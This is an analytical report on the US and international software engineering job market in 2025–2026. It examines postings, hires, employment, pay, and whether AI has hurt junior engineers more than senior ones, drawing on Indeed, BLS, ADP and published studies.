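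Orosz's *State of the software engineering job market in 2026*, published in May, gave a less positive picture based on Indeed's counts of job postings. Postings were up only in the United States and the United Kingdom, flat in Canada, and down in Germany and France.

Software's share of job postings can rise even when the number of software postings doesn't. If a country has 50 software postings out of 1,000 and the total falls to 900 with no change in software postings, software's share rises from 5% to 5.6%. Overall postings are weak in several countries, so the number of software postings is a safer guide than their share to whether engineers have more jobs to apply for.

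Some of these countries also started from a lower point. LeadDev reported that in July 2025, US technology postings were 36% below early 2020 levels, and that those in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France had fallen more sharply. Australia was the only country in Orosz's comparison with more software postings in early 2025 than in 2020.

These differences make it hard to explain the US figures by AI alone. French companies can buy the same coding agents as American ones, so if the agents affect hiring, another factor must determine whether it rises or falls. Orosz suspected that European companies were more cautious about hiring.

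### Openings at technology companies and actual hires

Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about building technology products, has published regular reports on the job market. His November report combines two private datasets. TrueUp tracks job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Live Data Technologies tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals, but its hiring figures in the report cover only the United States.

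Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that engineering openings grew by 29% through 2024 and 15% through 2025, but by just 2.5% over the past year. There were fewer openings in November than in March. He wrote that engineering openings had stalled for the first time in the history of his reports.

Hires had been falling for much longer. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number had dropped every year in between. Since January 2024, openings had risen by 44% while hires had fallen by 17%. (The three yearly growth rates multiply to 52%, not 44%, so the periods probably overlap.)

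The hiring trend is more reliable than the totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.7 million US software developers. If companies hired only 113,000 a year, all from other employers, the average developer would change jobs about once in fifteen years. That is implausibly rare, so Live Data probably misses many hires or defines software engineers narrowly. A dataset with gaps can still show a fall accurately if the gaps stay about the same size.

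LinkedIn's figures, which Boot.dev reproduces, suggest that hiring of software engineers had stopped falling. LinkedIn calculates its hiring rate from members who report a new employer, and sets the 2016 average at 1. The rate for software engineers reached about twice its 2016 level in late 2021, dropped sharply from mid-2022 to late 2023, then levelled off. By December 2025 it had risen slightly to 0.93, close to the 0.94 for all US workers, so by this measure hiring had weakened since 2016 about as much for engineers as a group as for workers overall. The rate for entry-level engineers was lower, at 0.78.

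Live Data and LinkedIn both show that hiring collapsed after the boom, but they differ on what happened next. Neither covers the second half of 2026, when postings on Indeed rose fastest, so any hires from those postings will appear only in later data.

Product managers, who decide what a product should do and in what order to build it, fared better than engineers. Their openings rose 56% from the start of 2023, against 43% for engineering, and their share of hires in the five core product roles that Rachitsky follows grew from 16% in 2021 to 21%. This would be expected if AI lowered the cost of writing code and left companies short of people to decide what to build. But the number of product manager jobs is small. *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported about 7,300 openings for product managers at technology companies in March 2026, compared with more than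 67,000 for engineers.

### Why have openings risen while hires fell?

Rachitsky's explanation is that "landing great engineers is getting harder," meaning that companies want more people than they can find. That may well be part of the reason, but it assumes that each opening is a real attempt to hire and that the two datasets describe the same employers.

TrueUp's openings and Live Data's hires cover different jobs. TrueUp excludes consultancies and companies outside the technology industry, which employ a large share of developers, and it includes jobs abroad. In March, only 26,000 of its 67,000 engineering openings were in the United States, whereas Live Data's hires are all American. Openings could therefore grow abroad while American hires fell, but this can't be the main explanation for the difference, because the San Francisco Bay Area's share of engineering openings was rising.

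Indeed's index, by contrast, tracks start-ups and probably Big Tech poorly, according to Orosz, though he thought it showed the right direction. On Indeed, he found 663 Microsoft jobs when Microsoft itself listed more than 1,000 with "software" in them, and he struggled to find several start-ups' vacancies.

The two measures of openings have moved in opposite directions for most of the period. TrueUp's engineering openings grew 29% through 2024, while Indeed's software postings fell 8% in the year to February 2025. In 2026 the pattern reversed. TrueUp's count slipped after March, while Indeed's index rose from about 71 to about 80 by October. One possible explanation is that technology companies started recruiting again first and other employers followed two years later.

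The size of the gap between US postings and hires depends on which count of postings is used. Indeed's index fell 8% in the year to February 2025, to 66, which implies that it was at about 72 a year earlier, almost exactly its level on 1 May 2026. So between early 2024 and spring 2026, US hires fell by 17% while postings hardly changed by Indeed's count. That gap is much smaller than the one between a 44% rise in postings and a 17% fall in hires.

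#### Slower hiring

Openings can rise while hires fall if each vacancy stays open longer, because openings are the jobs unfilled at a given moment and hires are the jobs filled over a period. For example, a company that starts recruiting for ten jobs a month and fills each after two months has 20 open at any time. If it cuts back to 8.3 jobs a month, 17% fewer, but takes three and a half months to fill each, it has 29 open.

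Vacancies would have to stay open about 73% longer than in January 2024 to explain the whole gap between TrueUp's openings and Live Data's hires, but only about 20% longer to explain the gap between Indeed's postings and the same hires. An Indeed vice-president told Axios (2026) that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. His figure covers all occupations and starts from an earlier date, but it suggests that slower hiring could explain most of the smaller gap and only a modest part of the larger one.

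#### Floods of applications

Irrelevant applications give employers a reason to hire more slowly. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026) draws on accounts from more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers, who described a market in which, in Orosz's words, "nobody finds each other". Mike Julian, who runs DuckBill Group, said it received about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two were relevant. He had mostly stopped taking them seriously, though he knew he would almost certainly miss a good one.

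Applicants use AI to tailor their CVs to each advertisement, so nearly every CV looks impressive and employers learn little from it. One manager in Berlin asked a candidate for a senior job which architectural principles he had used, and the candidate named three kinds of team meeting. Some applicants are fake, and others send someone else to the interview. One engineer in Amsterdam applied for 30 to 40 positions with a "handcrafted" CV and got no replies.

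Some applicants are strong. A head of engineering in Seattle received 800 CVs for one post over three months, many from people with solid experience at large technology companies. Sorting that many applications takes time, even when many are good. Other managers said they could hardly find anyone qualified for their most senior jobs. A staff engineer said the people his company wanted had good jobs and were holding on to them "for dear life".

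Many companies have responded by hiring through referrals and direct approaches, as The Pragmatic Engineer had already found in 2025. This makes advertisements a worse guide to hiring, but it doesn't by itself explain the gap between openings and hires. When a company fills a job through a former colleague without advertising it, that adds a hire but no opening, which narrows the gap. Referrals widen the gap only if the company also leaves up an advertisement and doesn't read the applications.

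#### Advertisements that nobody fills

Some employers advertise jobs they aren't trying to fill, known as ghost jobs. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) studied them using interview reports on the employer-review site Glassdoor. One motive, according to the paper, is to keep a supply of candidates for specialised posts in case somebody leaves suddenly. Another, according to Axios, is to make the company look as though it is growing.

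Ghost jobs are common, but they can explain a widening gap only if their share of postings has risen, and it seems to have been steady. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, puts the share at 18–22% in a typical quarter. An earlier Greenhouse figure, reported by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, was about 20% in any quarter since 2022. If 20 of every 100 openings in January 2024 were ghosts, and total openings then rose to 144 while real ones fell by 17%, from 80 to 66, ghosts would make up 54% of the total. Greenhouse's figures are far below that, though they cover all kinds of jobs, and the share in engineering could be higher.

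Hires per posting had also halved across the whole economy since 2019, according to Revelio Labs research cited by SHRM. So most of the gap between openings and hires is probably not specific to engineers, and AI's effect on coding is unlikely to be the main cause. AI's effect on job applications is a more likely one.

### How one market produces opposite headlines

In late 2025, CIO Dive used Indeed's data to report that technology postings were down nearly a third from their pre-pandemic level. Six months later, Burleigh, also using Indeed's data, reported in a headline that demand was growing strongly for the jobs most exposed to AI. Both were accurate because software postings had risen 14% in a year but were still 28% below their February 2020 level.

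Rachitsky's tone changed even faster between his two reports of 2026. In March, he wrote that engineering openings were the highest in years and that AI had not slowed demand for engineers, "at least not yet". He also took a surge in openings for technology recruiters as a sign that growth would last. In November, he wrote that demand for engineers had stalled, but he again suggested that record demand for recruiters might be a sign of more engineering jobs to come. Companies might want more recruiters simply because they have many more applications to read.

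The table gives the change in each measure up to its latest available figure.

| Measure | Starting point | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US software postings (Indeed) | 2022 peak | −65% |
| US software postings (Indeed) | February 2020 | −18% |
| US software postings (Indeed) | 7 February 2025 | +24% |
| US software postings (Indeed) | May 2025 low | +34% |
| Engineering openings at technology companies (TrueUp) | January 2024 | +44% |
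| Engineering openings at technology companies (TrueUp) | A year earlier | +2.5% |
| US software engineers hired (Live Data) | 2022 peak | −53% |
| US software engineers hired (Live Data) | January 2024 | −17% |
| US hiring rate for software engineers (LinkedIn) | 2016 average | −7% |

Employers still advertise for fewer engineers than they did in February 2020. To judge whether they want as many engineers as they used to, that month is a better baseline than 2022, which was an extraordinary boom, or May 2025, which was the worst month. For the forecasts that AI leaders made in early 2025, it makes more sense to measure from when they made them. Since then, advertisements for engineers have risen by about a quarter, but the count of hires, which ends in April 2026, shows no recovery yet.

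## Are fewer engineers employed, and what are they paid?

The United States has more software developers than before the pandemic but fewer computer programmers. Combined employment in the two occupations grew about 16% between 2019 and 2025, while total employment grew about 4%. But growth slowed sharply after 2022, and official figures show no sign of a general surge in pay.

### How many developers and programmers are there?

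The longest-running count comes from the Current Population Survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* lists the number employed in 2019. The 2025 number is the labour force minus the unemployed, both from the bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The table adds two other counts, one from the bureau's projections programme, which relies mainly on employers' reports, and one from Data USA, a site that compiles government statistics.

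| Count | Developers | Programmers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey, 2019 | 1,815,000 | 454,000 | 2,269,000 |
| Household survey, 2025 | 2,254,000 | 381,000 | 2,635,000 |
| Change, 2019–2025 | +24% | −16% | +16% |
| Data USA, 2024 | 2,019,000 | 298,000 | 2,317,000 |
| Projections programme, 2024 | 1,694,000 | 121,000 | 1,815,000 |

The projections programme's newer figure for developers is 1,717,800 for 2025, up 1.4% from 1,693,800 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

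Some of the growth in the household survey since 2019 may come from changes in the job categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has renamed the developer category since then, and the number of web developers has fallen steeply, so some of them may now be counted as software developers. Including web developers and web designers in the total for both years avoids most of this problem, and the total still grows by about 12.5%. The 2025 averages also leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, so the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with earlier years.

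The household tables give no margins of error for single occupations. Data USA's *Software developers* and its page on programmers give them separately for men and women, and the combined margins are about 2% for developers and 4% to 5% for programmers. The household survey's count of programmers is probably less precise than Data USA's margin suggests, because it fluctuates from year to year. It fell by 10% in 2016, for example, in a decade when it otherwise barely changed. A one-year change of that size in the number of programmers may therefore mean very little, but the 24% rise in developers over six years is much too large to be noise.

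### Did programming jobs collapse?

The Washington Post correctly reported that programmer employment had fallen to its lowest level since 1980, but most of the decline came long before AI could write useful code. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which covers full-time employees whom the household survey classes as programmers, fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 431,000 in 2009 and 352,000 in 2025. About three-quarters of the fall had happened by 2009.

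The recent drop looked alarming because it was so fast. VICE, summarising the Post's report, put it at 27.5% in two years, while developer jobs fell only 0.3%. The full-time count fell similarly, from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024. However, the 2022 count was unusually high, and the count rose 8% in 2025. From 2021 to 2025, it fell 9%.

Some of the decline may reflect a change in how jobs are labelled. In the household survey, analysts assign people an occupation based on the job title and duties they report. Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, examined a public sample of these descriptions from a similar Census survey in 2018. Some people classed as developers had written "write code" or "computer programmer", while some classed as programmers had written "design and implement software". Crane and Soto also trained a model to recognise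 descriptions of programming and found that developers' duties were among the closest to programmers'. The government's list of developers' tasks, by contrast, mentions coding only in passing.

Employers seem to classify programmers and developers differently from households. There are about three times as many programmers in the household survey as in the projections programme's figures. Many people listed as programmers in the survey must be listed as something else in the programme's figures, most likely developers. This can't explain the whole gap, since there are also more developers in the household survey.

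Relabelling distorts the smaller category much more than the larger one. If 50,000 programmers started calling themselves software engineers, the household count of programmers would fall by 13%, but the count of developers would rise by only 2%.

Adding the two categories together removes this problem. If the two-year changes VICE reported applied to about 400,000 programmers and 2 million developers, the combined total fell by about 5%. By 2025, the total was still well above its 2019 level.

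The two titles are not interchangeable, though. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, 35% more than the median programmer, who earned $100,390, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers evidently use the programmer category for lower-paid jobs that probably involve less design. Programmers are also older, with an average age of 44.6, compared with 39.1 for developers, according to Data USA. This could be because newcomers mostly get the newer title, or because employers have stopped recruiting programmers.

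### Growth has slowed to about 1% a year

Crane and Soto grouped all occupations in which programming is an important skill, to avoid relying on job titles. Their "coders" include developers, programmers, database administrators, web developers and some scientists, and make up about 3.7% of US employment. The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 1% a year from then until early 2026.

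The slowdown was greatest in technology. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, their number had been growing by about 6% a year, but that growth stopped. In other industries, growth fell from about 4% a year to 2%. Many engineers work in those industries, including banking, manufacturing and insurance, so layoffs at well-known technology companies are a poor guide to the whole occupation.

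Payroll data, which cover everyone in an industry and not only its engineers, show the same break. Employment at software companies grew by almost 9% a year before the pandemic and by more than 10% a year from early 2020 to October 2022. Since then, it has been flat at software companies and has shrunk by a little over 1% a year in computer systems design, which includes much of the contract programming done for other businesses.

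Crane and Soto corrected for a flaw in the household survey that would have made the slowdown look worse. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the survey showed total US employment growing by 0.3%, while payroll data, which are more reliable for totals, showed 1.2%. Without the correction, employment growth in many occupations would have appeared to slow when it hadn't. For the same reason, the uncorrected figure of 16% growth in developers and programmers since 2019 is more likely too low than too high.

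### Unemployment among software workers

In 2025, 3.3% of developers and 2.2% of programmers were unemployed, compared with 4.3% of all workers. But professionals usually have low unemployment. The rate across all professional and related occupations was 2.6%, so developers were somewhat more likely to be out of work than other professionals.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported higher unemployment rates for other software workers, at 7.1% for software testers, 7.8% for web designers and 10.6% for web developers. These groups are small (the web developers' rate represents about 8,000 unemployed people), so the exact figures are unreliable. Combining all five occupations gives a rate of about 3.5%.

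Programmers' unemployment rate can be low even as the occupation shrinks, because people may retire, move to other work or take a new title. Unemployment among developers can also be low when beginners find it very hard to get work, because the survey classes unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who works in a café while looking for a first engineering job counts as an employed café worker, and one who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation.

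### What does the bureau expect by 2035?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the number of developers to grow much faster than overall employment, but it has cut its projection substantially. The figures below come from three successive editions of its projections. The newest figure for programmers comes from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data.

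| Decade | Developers | Programmers | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6% | +3% |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | −7.3% | +3.5% |

In its latest projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 174,700, or 10.2%, over a decade, to about 1.9 million. Its previous projection was an increase of 267,700. The new rate is about 1% a year, which would continue the slow growth since 2022. The bureau expects about 95,300 openings a year, 82% of them to replace people who leave the occupation.

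The bureau expects companies to need more developers to build AI products, robots and connected devices. But in its 2025 edition, it also expected companies to use AI to automate programmers' repetitive tasks.

However, the projections largely exclude the possibility AI leaders warned about. According to the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so its method can't produce mass unemployment. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the projected number of jobs would not change. AI could affect some industries more than others, but the bureau has no data to estimate those differences and considers guessing at them "highly speculative".

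The bureau adjusts for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change, on the grounds that technology has usually changed occupations gradually. This is sensible for a statistical agency, but it means the bureau will probably be late to recognise a sudden change. It acknowledges that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projected 10% growth assumes that AI will change occupations about as gradually as earlier technologies did, so it is not evidence against Amodei's forecast of a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

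The bureau released its first ranking of occupations by AI exposure with the 2026 projections. The ranking combines three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. Web developers are among the 206 occupations in the most exposed group, according to TechInformed.

### Were programmers' salaries rising fast?

In July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that programmers' salaries in Silicon Valley were rising extremely rapidly. Official national figures from May 2025 show no such rise.

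| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and software testers | $131,450 | $134,040 | +2.0% |
| Programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| All computer occupations | $105,990 | $109,470 | +3.3% |
| All workers | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' older profile of programmers, which gives a single median for developers and testers combined. Pay for both software groups rose more slowly than overall pay.

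According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026), wages in software development advertisements rose by 2.1% in the year to December 2025, the same as in the labour market overall. Indeed described the growth as volatile but heading in the right direction. Advertised wages should show changes in pay sooner than the official measure, because they cover only jobs on offer now, while the official survey pools three years of responses and includes people who have been in the same job for years.

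None of this disproves Altman's claim, which was only about Silicon Valley. The national median would not change even if the best-paid 10% of developers had their pay doubled. The official figures also exclude most bonuses, and technology companies pay many of their engineers partly in shares. Altman may well have been describing what OpenAI and its competitors were paying to attract scarce AI engineers. But that group's pay is weak evidence of demand for the other 1.7 million or so developers.

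### Why average pay can rise when companies hire fewer juniors

The modest rise in developers' pay may overstate how well individual engineers were doing, because losing lower-paid staff raises both the average and the median. This can hide a pay cut. Suppose a company employs 20 junior engineers at $90,000 and 80 experienced ones at $150,000, for an average of $138,000. If ten juniors leave without being replaced and the company cuts everyone else's pay by 2%, the average still rises by nearly 2%.

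Crane and Soto looked for a break in coders' average wages in 2022 and found none. They concluded that the main effect had been on the number of coders, not their wages, but cautioned that a shift towards older and more experienced workers could be hiding a change in pay. Checking this would require tracking pay over time for the same people, or for people with the same experience.

Relabelling can move the figures the other way. When a programmer who earns $100,000 is reclassified as a developer, the average pay for developers falls slightly, even though nobody's pay has changed.

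## Have junior engineers lost more than senior ones?

In the largest set of US payroll records, the number of young software developers has fallen sharply since late 2022, while the number of older ones has grown. Job advertisements have declined more evenly across junior and senior positions. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company that cuts hiring equally at every level will still see its youngest group of staff shrink fastest.

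### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million of them each month from January 2021 to September 2025. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22–25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while the number in older age groups kept growing.

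Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put this fall in a headline next to a 15% rise in software job listings, and dated the fall from 2024. But the fall began in late 2022, more than two years before the rise in listings, so the two figures cover mostly different periods.

The August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extends the data to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Developers and programmers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants and customer service staff. The paper found no widespread job displacement, since employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

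Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. If both groups started at 100, the exposed group would now be at 89 and the rest at 110. The exposed group is therefore 19% below the rest, which is the study's headline figure. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% figure is therefore not a fall in employment, and it is not specific to engineers, since the results barely change when the authors leave out all computer occupations. For developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large declines among 22–25-year-olds in July 2026, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The decline may have reached the next-youngest groups simply because people age. A company that hired fewer 23-year-olds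 in 2023 has fewer 26-year-olds in 2026, unless it recruits some from elsewhere.

The size of the decline depends partly on how the paper handles missing job titles. About 30% of workers have no title recorded, and the paper fills in many of these from the same person's earlier or later records. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with this method and by 8% without it.

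The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Many engineers work in those industries, so the difference in samples weakens conclusions about engineers less than conclusions about young workers in general.

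### Comparing young workers at the same employer

Young developers might have lost jobs because they tended to work for companies that were struggling for other reasons. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers of the same age at the same company.

Suppose a retailer loses sales and now employs 10% fewer young warehouse workers and 16% fewer young developers than in November 2022. The method attributes the 10% decline to the company's general trouble and measures only the extra decline among developers. For every 100 workers in each group in 2022, the retailer now has 90 warehouse workers and 84 developers, so the number of developers has fallen by about 7% relative to the number of warehouse workers.

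This is roughly the paper's current estimate for the most exposed fifth, which is much smaller than its earlier one. In November 2025, the paper reported a 16% relative decline. By August 2026, it used a better method of matching job titles to occupations, and the estimate was about 6.6%. With the stricter sample rules from the paper's first version, the estimate was about 5%, a gap that chance could easily have produced.

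The estimate for the second most exposed fifth of occupations was more robust, at 11–12%. But that group contains sales managers, lawyers and graphic designers, not software engineers. The evidence that young people lost ground within companies is therefore weakest for the group that includes software engineers.

The method has two other limits. It can't rule out a cause other than AI that affected only one occupation. If the retailer had hired too many developers during the pandemic, it would later have cut developers and not warehouse workers, whether or not AI could code. The method also works only for companies that employ both kinds of worker, so a start-up whose young staff are all developers adds nothing to the comparison.

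Occupations more exposed to AI also employ more graduates, and adjusting for education reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. The payroll data can't show whether this adjustment is correct. It is if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

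### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Separation rates for young workers fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. If companies were dismissing young staff and replacing them with AI, separations should have risen.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) used US résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that adopted generative AI with companies that did not. It found that adopters cut junior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their own results.

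Comparing companies that adopted AI with those that didn't measures AI's effect more directly than ranking occupations by their exposure to AI, because it uses what companies did. But companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company that has already decided to run a smaller, more experienced team may buy AI tools as part of that plan, and its junior hiring would then have fallen even without them.

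Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects of AI in Denmark were smaller than 1%, with no sign of the reduced demand for novices seen in the United States. Job postings also diverged between countries, and the technology alone can't explain either difference.

### Did senior advertisements fall just as much?

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) presents the main challenge to the idea that AI has hurt juniors most. It reports that junior and senior job postings in occupations highly exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior postings should have fallen much faster than senior ones. The decline also began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022.

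In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain the disproportionate decline in entry-level hiring well. In their August data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The adjustment therefore does little to rule out interest rates as a cause of the decline in entry-level software hiring, since cheap funding had supported much of the hiring boom in software.

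The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has partly conceded the point about timing. With its broadest set of adjustments, the declines in AI-exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. So not all of the fall in young developers' employment since late 2022 should be counted as an effect of AI.

Another study of job advertisements, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), suggests that employers changed senior jobs before junior ones. It analysed 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to judge how much of the work in each posting AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, employers advertised less work that AI could speed up. For senior jobs, about 71% of the change came from advertising different jobs. For junior jobs,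 employers also rewrote much of the work in the jobs they continued to advertise.

Wang and colleagues measured the content of postings across all occupations, not the number of people hired, so their findings don't show whether juniors or seniors lost more jobs. But the findings complicate comparisons over time, because a junior developer vacancy in 2025 may ask for different skills from one in 2021, even if the title is the same.

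### Three definitions of a junior

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "junior", which researchers define in three ways.

| Definition | Who or what counts as junior | What it misses | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Workers aged 22–25 | A 35-year-old in her first engineering job | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Job level | People in entry-level roles | Differences in what companies mean by the same title | Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger |
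| Advertised seniority | Vacancies aimed at beginners | Who gets the job, and whether anyone does | Iscenko and Curto Millet |

Hiring of new graduates can fall much more than hiring of experienced engineers even if junior and senior job advertisements fall by the same percentage. Suppose both fall by 40% between 2022 and 2025, with junior advertisements dropping from 100 to 60. If new graduates got 80% of the junior jobs in 2022 but only 50% in 2025, because experienced engineers were also applying for them, the number of graduates hired would fall from 80 to 30.

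Even if employers cut hiring equally at every level, headcount falls faster among young workers. Suppose a company has 100 developers aged 22–25 and 400 older ones. Each year, 25 of the younger group turn 26 and join the older group, and the company hires 25 new young developers. It also loses 40 older developers and hires 15 others in that age group, so both groups stay the same size.

Now suppose the company cuts all hiring by 40%, to 15 young developers and 9 older ones. After a year, it has 90 young developers, a fall of 10%, and 394 older ones, a fall of 1.5%. Its payroll makes it look as though the company singled out beginners, even though it cut hiring by the same percentage in both groups.

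This reconciles much of the evidence. If hiring fell more in exposed occupations than in others at every level of seniority, as the job advertisements suggest, payroll records would show a large decline among young people in those occupations and almost none among older people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general hiring slowdown could hit young workers in exposed jobs hardest, because many enter the workforce at 22 or later, after university. But they also find a gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where entry patterns are more similar across occupations.

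A better test is young people's share of new hires, which would not change if hiring fell by the same percentage at every age. In the ADP data, that share fell more between 2019 and 2025 in occupations with higher AI exposure, by about one extra percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical difference between occupations). If young people had been 20% of hires, a one-point fall would mean about 5% fewer young hires for the same total. Nearly half of this change had already happened in 2022, so AI probably caused only part of it.

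The result also depends on the data. Lambert and Schindler (2026) ran the same analysis on online professional profiles, defined juniors by job level instead of age, and adjusted for how much of the work people could do remotely. The link with AI exposure then disappeared, whereas the same adjustment strengthened it in the ADP data. The samples and definitions both differ, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

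Young engineers have clearly lost more jobs than older ones. Judging by the share of new hires, employers also seem to have become at least slightly less willing to hire beginners than experienced engineers, but this is less certain. Senior roles also made up most of the growth in software job ads after May 2025.

### Why AI might affect beginners more

One possible reason is that beginners rely more on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, such as the rules of a programming language. Experienced engineers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as knowing which part of an old payment system tends to fail at the end of the month. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at supplying codified knowledge.

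The payroll data offer some support. The decline among 22–25-year-olds is larger in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude than in those where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. This relationship weakens steadily with age. But young people's employment also grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. That pattern largely disappears once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates, so it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general.

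After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22–25 than for older developers, which is not what we would expect if demand for beginners had simply collapsed. The difference later narrowed, and it may be partly due to employers hiring fewer of the lowest-paid beginners.

### Who will become the next senior engineers?

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior engineers in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they used AI for routine coding, first attempts at debugging and documentation, which they might once have given to beginners. A start-up founder who had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 said he had seen "no impact whatsoever". He could not think of anything a junior engineer did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month.

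One senior engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, but two contrasting workplaces are too few to establish this.

Their main worry is that beginners could lose the small tasks that teach them judgment. A senior engineer told them that AI had made code very easy to produce but hard to verify. Engineers learn to verify code partly by writing bad code and finding out why it fails. One student got the same grade in two similar university courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he didn't rely on ChatGPT. Another said she had presented AI-generated work during an internship without fully understanding it.

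Yu and Moon's study is useful evidence of how beginners might miss out on training, but not of how often they do. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts, and none of the eight juniors had started a career in the field. The juniors' comments about learning were mostly based on university, and it was the seniors who described the loss of junior work.

Companies also have a financial reason to leave training to others. Suppose a beginner costs $90,000 in her first year and does $60,000 worth of useful work. Her employer in effect spends $30,000 training her and gets it back only if she stays. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring her costs $85,000 more than using AI. The company then has to value her future skills much more highly to justify hiring her, and a competitor can still recruit her once she is trained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this weak incentive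 to train people who may leave as one reason employers might cut entry-level hiring first.

If every company waits for others to train beginners, experienced engineers will eventually become scarce. The shortage would take years to appear, because a beginner hired in 2025 might not become a senior engineer until the early 2030s. Employers' current difficulty filling senior posts is not evidence of this shortage, since today's senior engineers started their careers well before ChatGPT.

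The shortage may never come. Companies could respond to rising pay for senior engineers by training beginners again, or AI could become good enough to do senior work too. One of the Korean seniors expected children who grow up building things with AI to start their careers at a senior level. He was less hopeful about current juniors, whom he called "a bit in-between".

### Did AI leaders distinguish juniors from the whole occupation?

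In 2025, Amodei was the only one of the five leaders to forecast job losses specifically for beginners, and he meant entry-level office jobs in general. Zuckerberg and Google's Jeff Dean mentioned "mid-level" and "junior" engineers to describe how capable AI would become, not which employees companies would stop hiring. Altman, Pichai and Taylor made their forecasts about engineers or programmers as a single group.

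The distinction became clearer in January 2026, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis both spoke at Davos about effects on junior staff. By then, researchers had been reporting for several months that employment among young developers was falling.

Leaving out seniority made some forecasts look more contradictory than they were. If a company goes from 20 junior and 80 senior engineers to 10 junior and 95 senior, its engineering staff grows by 5% while its junior jobs fall by half. Pichai's forecast of a larger engineering staff and Amodei's warning about entry-level work could both be correct for that company. Pichai did not promise more openings for beginners, but a student who heard only his forecast might have expected them.

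## How much of the fall in hiring did AI cause?

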